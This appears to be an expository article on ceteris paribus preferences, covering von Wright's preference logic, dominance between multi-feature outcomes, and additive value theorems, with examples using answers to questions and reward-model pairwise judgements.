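# Ceteris paribus preference, and what pairwise judgements mean when options differ in many features

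## What "other things being equal" means in a preference

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference is a preference for one value of a feature over another between options that are otherwise the same. Most people leave this condition unstated. Someone who says that short meetings are better than long ones does not mean that a short meeting that settles nothing is better than a long one that settles a great deal. Georg Henrik von Wright built a system of logic around the notion in 1963, and it is also used in value theory, economics and computer science. Much the same difficulty arises in all these fields, because people state preferences about features, such as a low price or a correct answer, but have to choose between complete options that differ in many features at once.

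### Preferences between complete outcomes

A feature is one respect in which options can differ, and an outcome is a complete option, described by the values of all its features. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) is a paper on how a computer can store a person's preferences. It lists the features, gives each one a finite set of possible values, and treats every combination of values, one for each feature, as an outcome.

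Suppose someone asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and the answers differ only in whether they are correct or incorrect, concise or long-winded, and polite or rude. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. A polite one-line reply giving the correct year, 1989, is one outcome, and a rude page-long reply giving 1991 is another.

The basic relation between outcomes is weak preference. A judge weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she finds A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other relations from this one. The judge strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent (A ∼ B) when both hold. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable for her, meaning that she finds neither better but does not find them equally good. Her preferences are incomplete if any pair of outcomes is incomparable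 for her.

Economists and decision theorists commonly assume that there are no such gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the gaps by how they might close. Some can close in only one way, because the judge already has a preference and discovers it by learning more or thinking harder. Others could close in several ways, and nothing so far determines which. Still others cannot be closed by reflection, usually because the advantages of the two options have no common measure. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

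Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, since both leave the judge without a favourite. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish them with a trolley example. If a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, the judge has little reason to spare either. If it will hit either her mother or a thousand other people, she has strong reasons to spare both, and may have no way to weigh those reasons against each other. If she is forced to choose, her choice in either case will be recorded exactly as a considered preference would be. Flanigan and Si argue that at best the forced choice hides the conflict, and at worst the judge answers arbitrarily and analysts draw the wrong conclusion from the data.

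### Claims about a feature

"Correct answers are better than incorrect ones" is a different sort of statement because it names no particular outcomes. Four of the eight answers about the Berlin Wall are correct and four are incorrect, so 16 pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. A speaker could mean all 16 pairs or only some of them.

Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, illustrates the narrower meaning with a remark he made while discussing with his wife what table to buy. He said that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square table that does not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and the like, not that any round table is better than any square one. On this reading, the claim about correct answers covers only the four of the 16 pairs in which the two answers are equally concise and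 equally polite. In the other 12, the answers differ in conciseness or politeness, and a person can accept the claim without taking a position on them.

Having preferences between outcomes does not imply having a general preference about a feature, or vice versa. One judge may rank all eight answers from best to worst, although no general claim about conciseness is true of her ranking, because she likes brevity in some answers and dislikes it in others. Another may be quite sure about correctness, conciseness and politeness taken one at a time but have no view on whether a rude truth is better than a polite falsehood. So knowing that a judge definitely prefers one complete answer to another is not enough to establish what that preference shows about any single feature.

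Claims that compare two different features, such as "correctness is better than politeness", need even more care, because an answer can be both correct and polite, whereas it can't be both correct and incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat. Her preference could be any of three comparisons between complete outcomes. She may be comparing a dog and no cat with a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both animals than only the cat. If she already owns a dog, she may mean that she would rather have only the dog than both.

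### How little the feature preferences settle

Suppose a judge prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, concise answers to long-winded ones, and polite answers to rude ones. Each preference holds other things being equal, whatever the other two features are. Someone who knows these three preferences can easily tell which answer the judge prefers in some pairs, but not in others.

| Kind of pair | Answer A | Answer B | What follows |
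|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | correct, concise, rude | incorrect, concise, rude | A is better |
| Dominance | correct, concise, rude | incorrect, long-winded, rude | A is better |
| Conflict | correct, long-winded, rude | incorrect, concise, polite | nothing |

The answers in a matched pair differ on only one listed feature, so the judge's preference about that feature applies directly. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The dominance verdict in the table takes two steps, each a matched pair. The correct, concise, rude answer beats the correct, long-winded, rude one, which beats the incorrect, long-winded, rude one. If the judge's preferences are transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then the first answer also beats the last. No such chain connects the two conflicting answers, because any route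 from one to the other makes at least one feature worse at some step.

Boutilier and colleagues call ceteris paribus statements "relatively weak" for this reason. With two features, the statements determine the best and worst outcomes but leave the two in the middle unranked. If the best outcome is unavailable, the judge has to trade one feature against the other, and her separate preferences don't specify how much each feature matters relative to the other.

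When two outcomes differ in *k* yes/no features, one or the other has the better value on each feature, so there are 2^*k* possible patterns of advantage. Dominance holds in only two of them: A is better on all *k* features, or B is. That is 2/2^*k*, or 2^(1−*k*), of the patterns, which means all of them when *k* = 1, half when *k* = 2, a quarter when *k* = 3, and 1 in 512 when *k* = 10. The eight answers form 28 pairs, which divide as follows.

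| Number of features that differ | Pairs | Pairs that dominance settles | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 19 | 9 |

The three preferences settle 19 of the 28 pairs and rule out most rankings. Leaving ties aside, eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and only 48 of these fit the preferences. All 48 agree on the 19 pairs, but they disagree on each of the other nine, which are the only pairs where the judge would have to give something up.

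The share of pairs that dominance settles falls quickly as features are added. With *n* yes/no features, dominance settles 3^*n* − 2^*n* of the 2^(*n*−1) × (2^*n* − 1) pairs. Ten features give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, of which dominance settles 58,025, or about 11%. Nobody could work through half a million pairs one by one, so people rely on general claims about features.

The share 2^(1−*k*) comes from counting patterns, and it is also a frequency if every pattern is equally likely. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) obtain the same expression as the probability that one of two arbitrary solutions dominates the other, assuming that ties are negligible and that the comparison on each objective is independent of the rest. Dominance is more common than the formula implies when good values tend to occur together, as when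 a well-informed writer is both accurate and brief, and rarer when one good quality comes at the expense of another. Allmendinger and colleagues also ran simulations with options made up of ten yes/no choices. The share of options that no other option dominated was below 5% with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

In a pairwise judgement, a judge sees two outcomes together and chooses the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such judgements so that it gives each response a single score. Each judgement is a preference between whole responses, but the question of what the score rewards (accuracy, for instance, or mere length) is about their features.

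*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence with three tips. The other has headings, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits with reasons, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. The two differ at least in length, layout, tone, amount of advice and amount of explanation. If these were five yes/no features, one answer would dominate the other, by being better on all five, in only one of every 16 possible patterns, and even that assumes agreement on which value of each feature is better. A judge who picks the longer answer may definitely prefer it, but we can't tell from her choice whether she liked the layout or put up with it for the sake of the advice.

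### Three questions about any such claim

The claim that one feature value is better than another, other things being equal, has a definite meaning only for someone who can say what the other things are. Hansson's list of them ends in "etc.", and what the "etc." includes can matter a good deal. Suppose a judge prefers concise answers, other things being equal. If the other things include the amount of information, she prefers answers that make the same points in fewer words. If they don't, she may also prefer answers that make fewer points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) discusses a man who prefers red wine to white, though not when the red is poisonous and the white is not. On the equality reading, his claim covers only pairs of wines that are the same in everything but colour. If poison is among the other things, this excludes a poisonous red paired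 with a safe white, but it still includes pairs in which both wines are poisonous. On the normality reading, "other things being equal" means "other things being normal", so his claim doesn't cover poisonous wine at all.

Pairs that differ in only one feature may also not exist. The eight answers about the Berlin Wall were easy to handle because they covered every combination of the three features. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give an example in which some combinations are missing. Their population has five members: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, short and fat. Suppose someone prefers taller to shorter and thinner to fatter, other things being equal. These preferences rank the tall and thin member above the tall and trim one. They do not rank the short and fat member against anyone, although he is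 worst on both counts, because nobody else shares his height or his weight. Doyle and Wellman point out that adding fictitious individuals, such as a short and trim one, would link him to the others through a chain of comparisons, but the judge must then have preferences about cases that never occur. Some combinations are also missing among answers to questions. Hardly any one-line answer contains a full explanation, so a judge will seldom see two answers that match on explanation and differ only in whether they are one line long.

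Even where every matched pair exists, the judge's preference may change with the values held fixed. When it does not, decision theorists call this preferential independence. In the definition that Boutilier and colleagues use, x₁ and x₂ are values of the features being compared, y₁ and y₂ are values of all the others, and independence requires that x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂, for every choice of values. The calculations above depend on it, but a judge could easily violate it. She may prefer concise answers when they are correct and long-winded answers when they are incorrect, because a long wrong answer gives the reader more chances to notice the mistake. She then has a definite preference in all four matched pairs for conciseness, choosing the concise answer in two and the long-winded answer in the other two. But "concise answers are better, other things being equal" is false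 of her, and so is the opposite claim. The dominance rule also cannot be applied as it stands, because she treats conciseness as an advantage in some answers and a drawback in others.

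## Von Wright's logic of preference, 1957 to 1972

In the 1950s, logicians began to write rules for preferences about features. The usual starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Sören Halldén's book *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957). Halldén compared states of affairs, such as an answer being correct or a person having a dog. He wrote p > q for "p is better than q" and p ≡ q for "p and q are equally good", and added both to ordinary propositional logic, where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if … then" and ↔ "if and only if".

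Two states of affairs can often hold together, so it is not obvious what p > q compares. Halldén answered with a rule that logicians now call conjunctive expansion:

p > q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p)

To prefer p to q is to prefer "p without q" to "q without p". Preferring a dog to a cat therefore means preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. This rule implies contraposition, which means that anyone who prefers p to q must prefer ¬q to ¬p. Expanding ¬q > ¬p gives (¬q ∧ p) > (¬p ∧ q), which is the same comparison.

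Halldén distinguished two senses of "equally good" and built a theory on each. In the positive sense, p and q are equally good if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. In the negative sense, they are equally good if neither is better, so incomparable states also count as equal. Using the negative sense, he proved that someone who is indifferent between p and ¬p, and between q and ¬q, cannot prefer p to q. If she did, contraposition would give ¬q > ¬p. If equally good states can replace each other, p > q becomes p > ¬q, and ¬q > ¬p becomes ¬q > p. These two preferences contradict each other.

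### The five principles of 1963

The Finnish philosopher von Wright adopted conjunctive expansion in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). In *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems*, Cvetković (1994) writes that von Wright started from the view that preferences between objects or actions reduce to preferences between states of affairs, and that every preference belongs to a particular person at a particular time.

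He also restricted his logic to intrinsic preferences, which a person has without any further reason. Someone's preference for claret over hock is intrinsic if she likes the taste better, but extrinsic if she prefers claret because it is better for her health.

The system rests on five principles:

1. Asymmetry: (p > q) → ¬(q > p). Nobody who prefers p to q also prefers q to p.
2. Transitivity: (p > q) ∧ (q > r) → (p > r). Anyone who prefers p to q and q to r prefers p to r.
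3. Conjunctive expansion: (p > q) ↔ ((p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q)). This is Halldén's rule.
4. Disjunctive distribution: (p ∨ q) > (r ∨ s) holds if and only if all four of these hold: (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r), (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s), (q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r) and (q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) > (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ s). Each way of getting the better side must beat each way of getting the worse side.
5. Amplification: (p > q) ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r)), where r is any proposition that does not occur in p or q. The preference must hold when r is true on both sides and when r is false on both sides.

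Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate distribution with a travel example. Someone who prefers flying to taking either a bus or a train prefers flying to taking a bus and prefers flying to taking a train.

Von Wright explained what p > q means by asking which changes a person would welcome. She could start from any of four situations.

| Starting situation | What preferring p to q means |
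|---|---|
| p and q | She would rather lose q and keep p than lose p and keep q |
| p but not q | She would rather stay as she is than exchange p for q |
| q but not p | She would rather exchange q for p than stay as she is |
| neither | She would rather gain p without q than gain q without p |

Every row compares the same two end points, p without q and q without p, as conjunctive expansion does. This assumes that the value of a change depends only on where it ends. A person who minds giving up what she has may prefer the dog if she owns the dog and the cat if she owns the cat. Von Wright's logic cannot represent her as preferring either.

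### The raincoat, the umbrella and the boots

Amplification is the principle that expresses "other things being equal". Van Benthem and colleagues explain it with a person who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. Let c stand for having the raincoat and u for having the umbrella. Expansion turns c > u into (c ∧ ¬u) > (u ∧ ¬c), which doesn't mention boots. Without a further rule, one might conclude that she prefers the raincoat without boots to the umbrella with boots. She may well prefer the umbrella with boots, because having boots matters more to her than whether she has the raincoat or the umbrella.

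Amplification by b replaces the single comparison with two:

(c ∧ ¬u ∧ b) > (u ∧ ¬c ∧ b)

(c ∧ ¬u ∧ ¬b) > (u ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬b)

Someone who prefers a raincoat, other things being equal, must prefer it when both options include boots and when neither does. Her preference implies nothing about pairs in which only one option includes boots.

Amplification thus makes preferential independence part of the meaning of p > q, and von Wright called such preferences unconditional. If someone prefers a raincoat (c) to an umbrella (u) when she has boots, but the umbrella to the raincoat when she doesn't, then c > u and u > c are both false. The notation doesn't record these two definite preferences, whereas the later CP-nets store such conditional preferences.

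Von Wright distinguished weak from strong indifference to deal with cases like hers. Two states are weakly indifferent if neither is preferred to the other, and strongly indifferent if neither is preferred under any circumstances. She is weakly but not strongly indifferent between the raincoat and the umbrella. Cvetković reports that von Wright introduced strong indifference to let one state replace another in a preference, so that if p > q, and q and r are strongly indifferent, then p > r. Weak indifference does not guarantee this, so Halldén's proof about the indifferent person needs strong indifference.

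### Testing a formula

Von Wright did not present his logic as a set of axioms from which to prove theorems. He gave a procedure for deciding whether a formula about preferences is a logical truth. The procedure rewrites the formula in a normal form, using expansion, distribution and amplification in that order, and then checks the result against asymmetry and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this formula:

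(p > ¬p) ∧ (¬q > q) → (p > q)

Let p mean that an answer is correct and q that it is rude. The formula then concerns someone who prefers correct answers over incorrect ones and non-rude answers over rude ones.

Expansion leaves both premises as they are, because "p without not-p" is simply p. It changes the conclusion to (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q). Distribution has nothing to do, since the formula contains no "or". Amplification then splits each premise by the letter that it lacks:

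- p > ¬p becomes (p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ q) and (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ ¬q).
- ¬q > q becomes (p ∧ ¬q) > (p ∧ q) and (¬p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q).

The conclusion already contains both letters, so it needs no splitting. The correct, polite answer is preferred to the correct, rude one, which is preferred to the incorrect, rude one. By transitivity, the correct, polite answer is preferred to the incorrect, rude one. This is the conclusion, so the formula is a logical truth. The proof is the dominance argument for pairs of answers, written in symbols.

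The result changes if q is something the person wants. If q means that the answer is polite, and the second premise is q > ¬q, then p > q compares a correct, rude answer with an incorrect, polite one. The two features conflict, and the premises do not determine which answer is preferred.

### Which things count as "everything else"

In most logics, a law remains a law whatever formula replaces one of its letters, but this is not true of amplification, the fifth principle. Replacing r with p produces (p ∧ ¬p) > (q ∧ ¬p), which ranks a contradiction above a state that may be possible. In the example, this would mean that she prefers having the raincoat in circumstances where she does not have it. Von Wright avoids this by requiring that r not already appear in the formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later axiomatic systems keep the first four principles but drop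 amplification because it cannot be combined with substitution.

The meaning of p > q also depends on which basic propositions are on the list. If the list contains only the raincoat and the umbrella, c > u involves one comparison. Adding boots raises the number to two, adding wind as well raises it to four, and *k* additional propositions raise it to 2^*k*. A preference that holds on a short list can therefore be false on a longer one, even though the person hasn't changed.

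Replacing a proposition can matter as much as adding one. Suppose we replace "she has boots" in the list with "she has both the raincoat and the boots, or neither". The new list describes the same eight situations, because the new proposition, together with whether she has the raincoat, determines whether she has boots. But if we hold the new proposition fixed as false, she has no boots with the raincoat and has boots with the umbrella. Amplification then requires the raincoat without boots to be better than the umbrella with boots, the comparison it was supposed to leave out. The new proposition is contrived, but the formal rules don't exclude it.

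Extrinsic preferences have a related problem. Suppose someone prefers claret to hock only because it is better for her health, and "she is healthy" is on the list. Amplification compares claret and hock when she is healthy in both cases and when she is unhealthy in both. With her health held fixed, she has no reason to prefer claret, so her preference disappears unless "she is healthy" is taken off the list.

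### Objections to conjunctive expansion

Conjunctive expansion fails when one state entails the other. Someone may prefer owning a spaniel to owning a dog of unspecified breed. Under the rule, we would compare "a spaniel and no dog" with "a dog and no spaniel", but nobody can own a spaniel without owning a dog. Cvetković notes that von Wright chose not to address preferences that involve contradictions or tautologies.

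Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa objected in 1966 to expansion even in cases where both states are possible. They judged a state by the pleasure or displeasure that it entails. Let p be the state in which it is false that there are three happy Greeks, and q the state in which there are two unhappy Romans. They held that p is better than q, because q entails displeasure and p does not. Expansion reverses this order, because "q without p" contains three happy Greeks as well as two unhappy Romans, and they thought this better than "p without q", which contains neither. In their second example, there being stones is no better in itself than there being no happy Americans, since neither entails any pleasure or displeasure. Expansion makes it better, because stones together with happy Americans are better than no stones and no happy Americans.

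Von Wright replied in 1972 that such criticism had not convinced him. The examples are a serious problem for a theory of how good a state is in itself, judged only by what it entails, but less of a problem for a theory of ceteris paribus preference, which compares larger situations that contain the states. In the first example, a person comparing the situations should care about the happy Greeks, even though q does not mention them.

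R. E. Jennings criticised the rule on different grounds in *Preference and choice as logical correlates* (1967). Van Benthem and colleagues report that he concluded that expansion is a principle of choice and not of preference. The rule fits a choice between exclusive options. A buyer who has room for one table and takes the round one gets the round table without the square one. But people can also have preferences about things they could have together, and then it is an extra assumption that preferring p to q means preferring p without q. Halldén moved towards choice in a 1966 system, where "x is better than y" means that we should choose x if we must choose between them.

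How far conjunctive expansion holds depends on what "better" means. In *Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics*, Suzuki (2008) ranks propositions by expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the worlds in which each proposition is true. Under this ranking, conjunctive expansion is provable only in a restricted form.

### What von Wright changed in 1972

Von Wright's 1963 system had no semantics, meaning it did not define when p > q is true. Van Benthem and colleagues call it almost purely syntactical, with rules for rewriting formulas used in place of such a definition. Nicholas Rescher offered a semantics in 1967 that, according to Cvetković, makes all of von Wright's principles true except one direction of disjunctive distribution. Later logicians, including van Benthem and colleagues, replaced the rewriting rules with explicit conditions on which worlds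 count as equal.

In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) argued that logicians had not agreed because they conflated several concepts of preference. He now began with preferences between possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be and so serve as outcomes. These preferences are asymmetric and connected, so of any two worlds the person considers, she prefers one to the other. A preference between states is "holistic", his word for ceteris paribus, if she has the corresponding preference between every two worlds that differ only in those states.

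He also changed the axioms. Cvetković reports that he dropped transitivity and studied a principle of value comparability in its place:

(p > q) → (p > r) ∨ (r > q)

Under the principle of comparability, if p is better than q, then any third state is worse than p or better than q. Transitivity follows because, given p > q and q > r, comparability yields p > r or r > q, and asymmetry excludes r > q, leaving p > r. The principle also makes the second kind of indifference unnecessary, because weak indifference then allows one state to replace another.

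Comparability is plausible for whole worlds, but it can fail for holistic preferences. Suppose a person choosing pairs of items most prefers a raincoat and umbrella, then a raincoat and hat, then an umbrella and hat. Among single items, she most prefers the hat, then the raincoat, then the umbrella. She prefers the raincoat to the umbrella both with a hat and without one, so that preference is holistic. But she prefers the raincoat to the hat only when she has an umbrella, and the hat to the umbrella only when she has no raincoat. Holistically, therefore, the hat is neither worse than the raincoat nor better than the umbrella, although she has a preference between any two of these combinations. Von Wright stressed that holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but do not form a linear order, and he blamed much of the earlier confusion on logicians who had missed this.

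Cvetković also quotes two definitions of preferring s to t under given circumstances. The first requires that every world in those circumstances with s and without t be preferred to every world with t and without s. The second requires that some world with s be preferred to some world with t, and that no world with t be preferred to any world with s, so it allows ties. Von Wright thought both reasonable and found no logical ground for choosing between them. Either can go wrong if the description of the circumstances leaves out something the person cares about. If the description doesn't mention boots, and she prefers the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without them, she does not count as preferring the raincoat on either definition.

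Finally, von Wright asked whether "good" can be defined in terms of "better". One proposal is that a state is good if a person holistically prefers it to its absence (p > ¬p). A state that she welcomes in some circumstances but not in others is then neither good nor bad. Von Wright concluded that this proposal conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He thought a more satisfying definition would need a world without any value to compare every other state with, so he took up G. E. Moore's idea of an "empty" world.

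## When each feature can be valued separately: theorems and objections, 1960 to 2002

Von Wright's logic can establish that someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, other things being equal, but not how much the difference matters to her. Around 1960, economists and psychologists took up that problem in a theory called conjoint measurement. They asked when each feature of an outcome can be given its own score so that adding the scores ranks complete outcomes exactly as the person does. Such scores exist only if her preferences are independent in a stronger sense than the dominance rule requires.

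### Independence for single features and for groups

Preferential independence, under which the ranking of some features' values stays the same whatever the other features are, can hold for one feature or for a group of features. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, call preferences weakly independent if this holds for each feature on its own, and independent if it holds for every group. (MCDM stands for "multiple criteria decision making".)

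When preferences are also complete and transitive, weak independence is enough for the dominance rule. But it guarantees nothing about exchanges, in which one feature gets worse as another gets better.

Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example with cars, bicycles and petrol. A commuter would rather drive to work than cycle, and ten gallons of petrol will run her car all week, so she prefers a car and ten gallons to a bicycle and ten gallons. Without petrol, she prefers the bicycle. Her preferences about the group "car and bicycle" therefore depend on the petrol. Asking her about one feature at a time might not reveal this, because she may never mind having an extra car, an extra bicycle or more petrol.

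Sometimes even weak independence fails. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and people who would like pizza today and steak tomorrow but not pizza on both days. They report that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of features and would add variety as a feature. This often restores independence, but it makes matched pairs harder to find. For example, if "how well the wine suits the dish" is a feature, nobody can change the wine from red to white while holding both the dish and the match fixed.

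### Scores that add up

An additive value function gives each outcome x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) the total

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

and x ≽ y holds exactly when V(x) ≥ V(y). Each vᵢ depends on one feature only, but it need not be a straight line. A second bathroom can add less to the value of a house than the first one did.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved the main theorem about such functions in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, later proved a slightly more general version. It has these conditions:

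- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- They are continuous. If A is better than B, every outcome close enough to A is also better than B. The features themselves must vary without gaps, as weight and duration do.
- They are independent for every group of features.
- At least three features matter, in the sense that changing one of them alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse.
- Every combination of feature values counts as an outcome.

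Under these conditions, an additive value function exists. Conversely, preferences that fit a continuous additive value function must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Two additive value functions for the same preferences can differ only in their unit and in the zero point of each feature's scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the result for decision analysts in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

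Bouyssou and Pirlot use the example of a consultant choosing an office to explain where the scores come from. One office has a 20-minute commute and 70% of her clients nearby. If the commute rose to 25 minutes, she would want 78% nearby to make up for it. If she started at 78%, she would want 88%. Both gains offset the same five minutes, so the step from 70% to 78% is worth as much to her as the step from 78% to 88%. Further questions of this kind produce a series of equally valuable steps, like the marks on a ruler. Continuity ensures that an exact match exists at each step, and independence ensures that the steps stay the same when the rent or the size of the office changes.

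Analysts seldom use this method because it requires exact judgements of indifference between imaginary options, and an error in one step carries over into the next. Some ask instead which feature is "more important", but Bouyssou and Pirlot regard that question as meaningless in an additive model. The consultant cannot say whether rent matters more than size until she knows how much rent and how much space are at stake.

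Features with only a few values, such as correct and incorrect, do not vary without gaps, and then independence is not enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with one feature that has values a, b and c and another that has values d, e and f. The person ranks the nine outcomes as follows:

ad ≻ bd ≻ ae ≻ af ≻ be ≻ cd ≻ ce ≻ bf ≻ cf

She prefers a to b and b to c, whatever the second feature is, and d to e and e to f, whatever the first is, yet no additive scores fit her ranking. She ranks af above be and be above cd, so the scores of a and f must add up to more than those of c and d. But she also ranks ce above bf and bd above ae. Adding the two corresponding inequalities and cancelling b and e gives c and d the higher total, which is a contradiction. No finite list of conditions guarantees additive scores for finite sets of every size, but linear programming can check any particular set.

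### Two features, and Gorman's shortcut

When only two features matter, the only groups to check are the two features themselves, so independence is no stronger than weak independence. Debreu's theorem then needs a further condition, which he took from a geometrical result by G. Thomsen. Suppose that

(x₁, x₂) ∼ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ∼ (z₁, x₂).

The Thomsen condition requires that if (x₁, x₂) ∼ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ∼ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ∼ (z₁, y₂). Additive scores must satisfy it, because each indifference means that the two options have equal total scores. Adding the equations for the first two indifferences and cancelling the scores of y₁ and x₂ gives the equation for the third.

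Bergstrom tests the value function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂² against the Thomsen condition. More of either good is always better, so the preferences are independent. The outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have value 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both have value 17. The condition would then make (1, 2) and (8, 0) equally good, but their values are 7 and 8, so no additive value function can represent these preferences.

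Additive scores can exist even when the formula contains a product. Bergstrom's other example is 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂). Taking logarithms turns it into ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), which is additive and gives the same ranking.

With many features, the difficulty is the number of groups. Leaving out the empty group and the group that contains everything, *n* features form 2^*n* − 2 groups, which is 6 for three features and 1,022 for ten. The economist W. M. Gorman found a shortcut in 1968. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates Gorman's theorem and extends it to choices under risk. Two groups overlap if they share a feature and neither contains the other. If preferences are independent for two overlapping groups, they are also independent for

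- all the features in either group;
- the features the groups share;
- the features in exactly one of the groups;
- what remains of each group without the shared features.

Suppose a buyer's preferences about price and size don't depend on location, and her preferences about size and location don't depend on price. By Gorman's theorem, her preferences about price and location don't depend on size, and her preferences about each single feature don't depend on the other two. Two checks therefore cover all three pairs and all three single features. For ten features in a list, nine checks are enough, one for each pair of neighbouring features. Each check is still a large task, because the preferences about a pair must stay the same for all values of the other eight features.

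The shortcut also requires that preferences over some features never turn into indifference when the other features change. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails for a weaker, "nonstrict" kind of independence, which rules out reversals but allows this change to indifference. Bergstrom's commuter meets only the weaker condition, because she prefers more petrol when she has a car and is indifferent when she has none.

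### Clear preferences without a fixed trade-off

A person can have a definite ceteris paribus preference about every feature and still have no fixed rate at which she would exchange one feature for another. Suppose she cares only about her total pay from a job. The job pays x an hour for y hours, plus a bonus of z, so its value to her is

V = xy + z.

All three amounts are positive, so raising any one of them raises her pay, whatever the other two are. She prefers a higher wage, other things being equal, and likewise more hours and a larger bonus. Now she compares a job with wage 2 and bonus 1 to a job with wage 1 and bonus 3.

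| Hours in both jobs | Value with wage 2, bonus 1 | Value with wage 1, bonus 3 | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | wage 1, bonus 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 5 | 11 | 8 | wage 2, bonus 1 |

Both jobs have the same hours, but which job is better depends on how many hours that is. At y hours, raising the hourly wage by 1 is worth y in bonus, so the exchange rate between wage and bonus changes with the hours. Her preferences are weakly independent, but they are not independent for the group "wage and bonus". They therefore cannot be represented by adding separate scores for wage, hours and bonus, even after rescaling.

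Matched pairs that differ in only one feature cannot reveal this interaction. She would choose the higher wage, the longer hours or the larger bonus in every such pair, and someone with additive preferences could give the same answers. To find the interaction, an analyst has to ask her to choose between a higher wage and a larger bonus, then repeat the question with different hours.

The analyst could also replace wage and hours with a single feature, total wages, w = xy. Value is then w + z, which is additive. But the new list leaves out the hourly wage, and there is still no single answer to how much a higher hourly wage is worth.

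When preferences are additive, each feature's score doesn't depend on the other features, but single-feature preferences still don't determine those scores. For example, two people may both ignore hours, with one valuing a job at x + z and the other at 3x + z, where x is the wage and z is the bonus. Both want a higher wage and a larger bonus. But if one job has x = 1 and z = 3 and another has x = 2 and z = 1, the first person prefers the job with the larger bonus, by 4 to 3, and the second prefers the job with the higher wage, by 7 to 6. Anyone who rates a response by adding up weighted scores for several features therefore needs more than single-feature preferences to set the weights.

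### How large an improvement is

Asking people directly how much an improvement is worth raises another difficulty. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, present it as an argument between themselves. Smith thinks independence for every group is enough to justify the usual additive model. Dyer agrees that it guarantees additive scores exist, but objects that analysts usually find them by asking about one feature in isolation, which requires a further assumption.

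In their example, a person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is her health on a scale from 0 to 1, l is the years she lives, and u(c) is a positive number that rises with her yearly consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so her preferences are independent for every group of features. If an analyst asks her which level of health lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally answer 0.6, because the value she places on a life rises linearly with health when years and consumption are fixed.

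For the additive scores, however, "halfway" means the level m at which she would give up as many years to go from 0.2 to m as to go from m to 1. For a life of 50 years, m is about 0.447, and she would give up 40 years for either improvement. An analyst who bases the scores on the answer 0.6 and adds them up can rank some lives in the wrong order.

The direct question is reliable only if an improvement in one feature is equally large whatever the other features are. Smith and Dyer call this condition difference independence. It fails here because better health is worth more to someone who has longer to live, even though better health is always preferable. Some economists doubt that comparing the sizes of improvements means anything. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if anyone asked him to make such a comparison, he would ask what the question meant.

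### Matched cases in ethics

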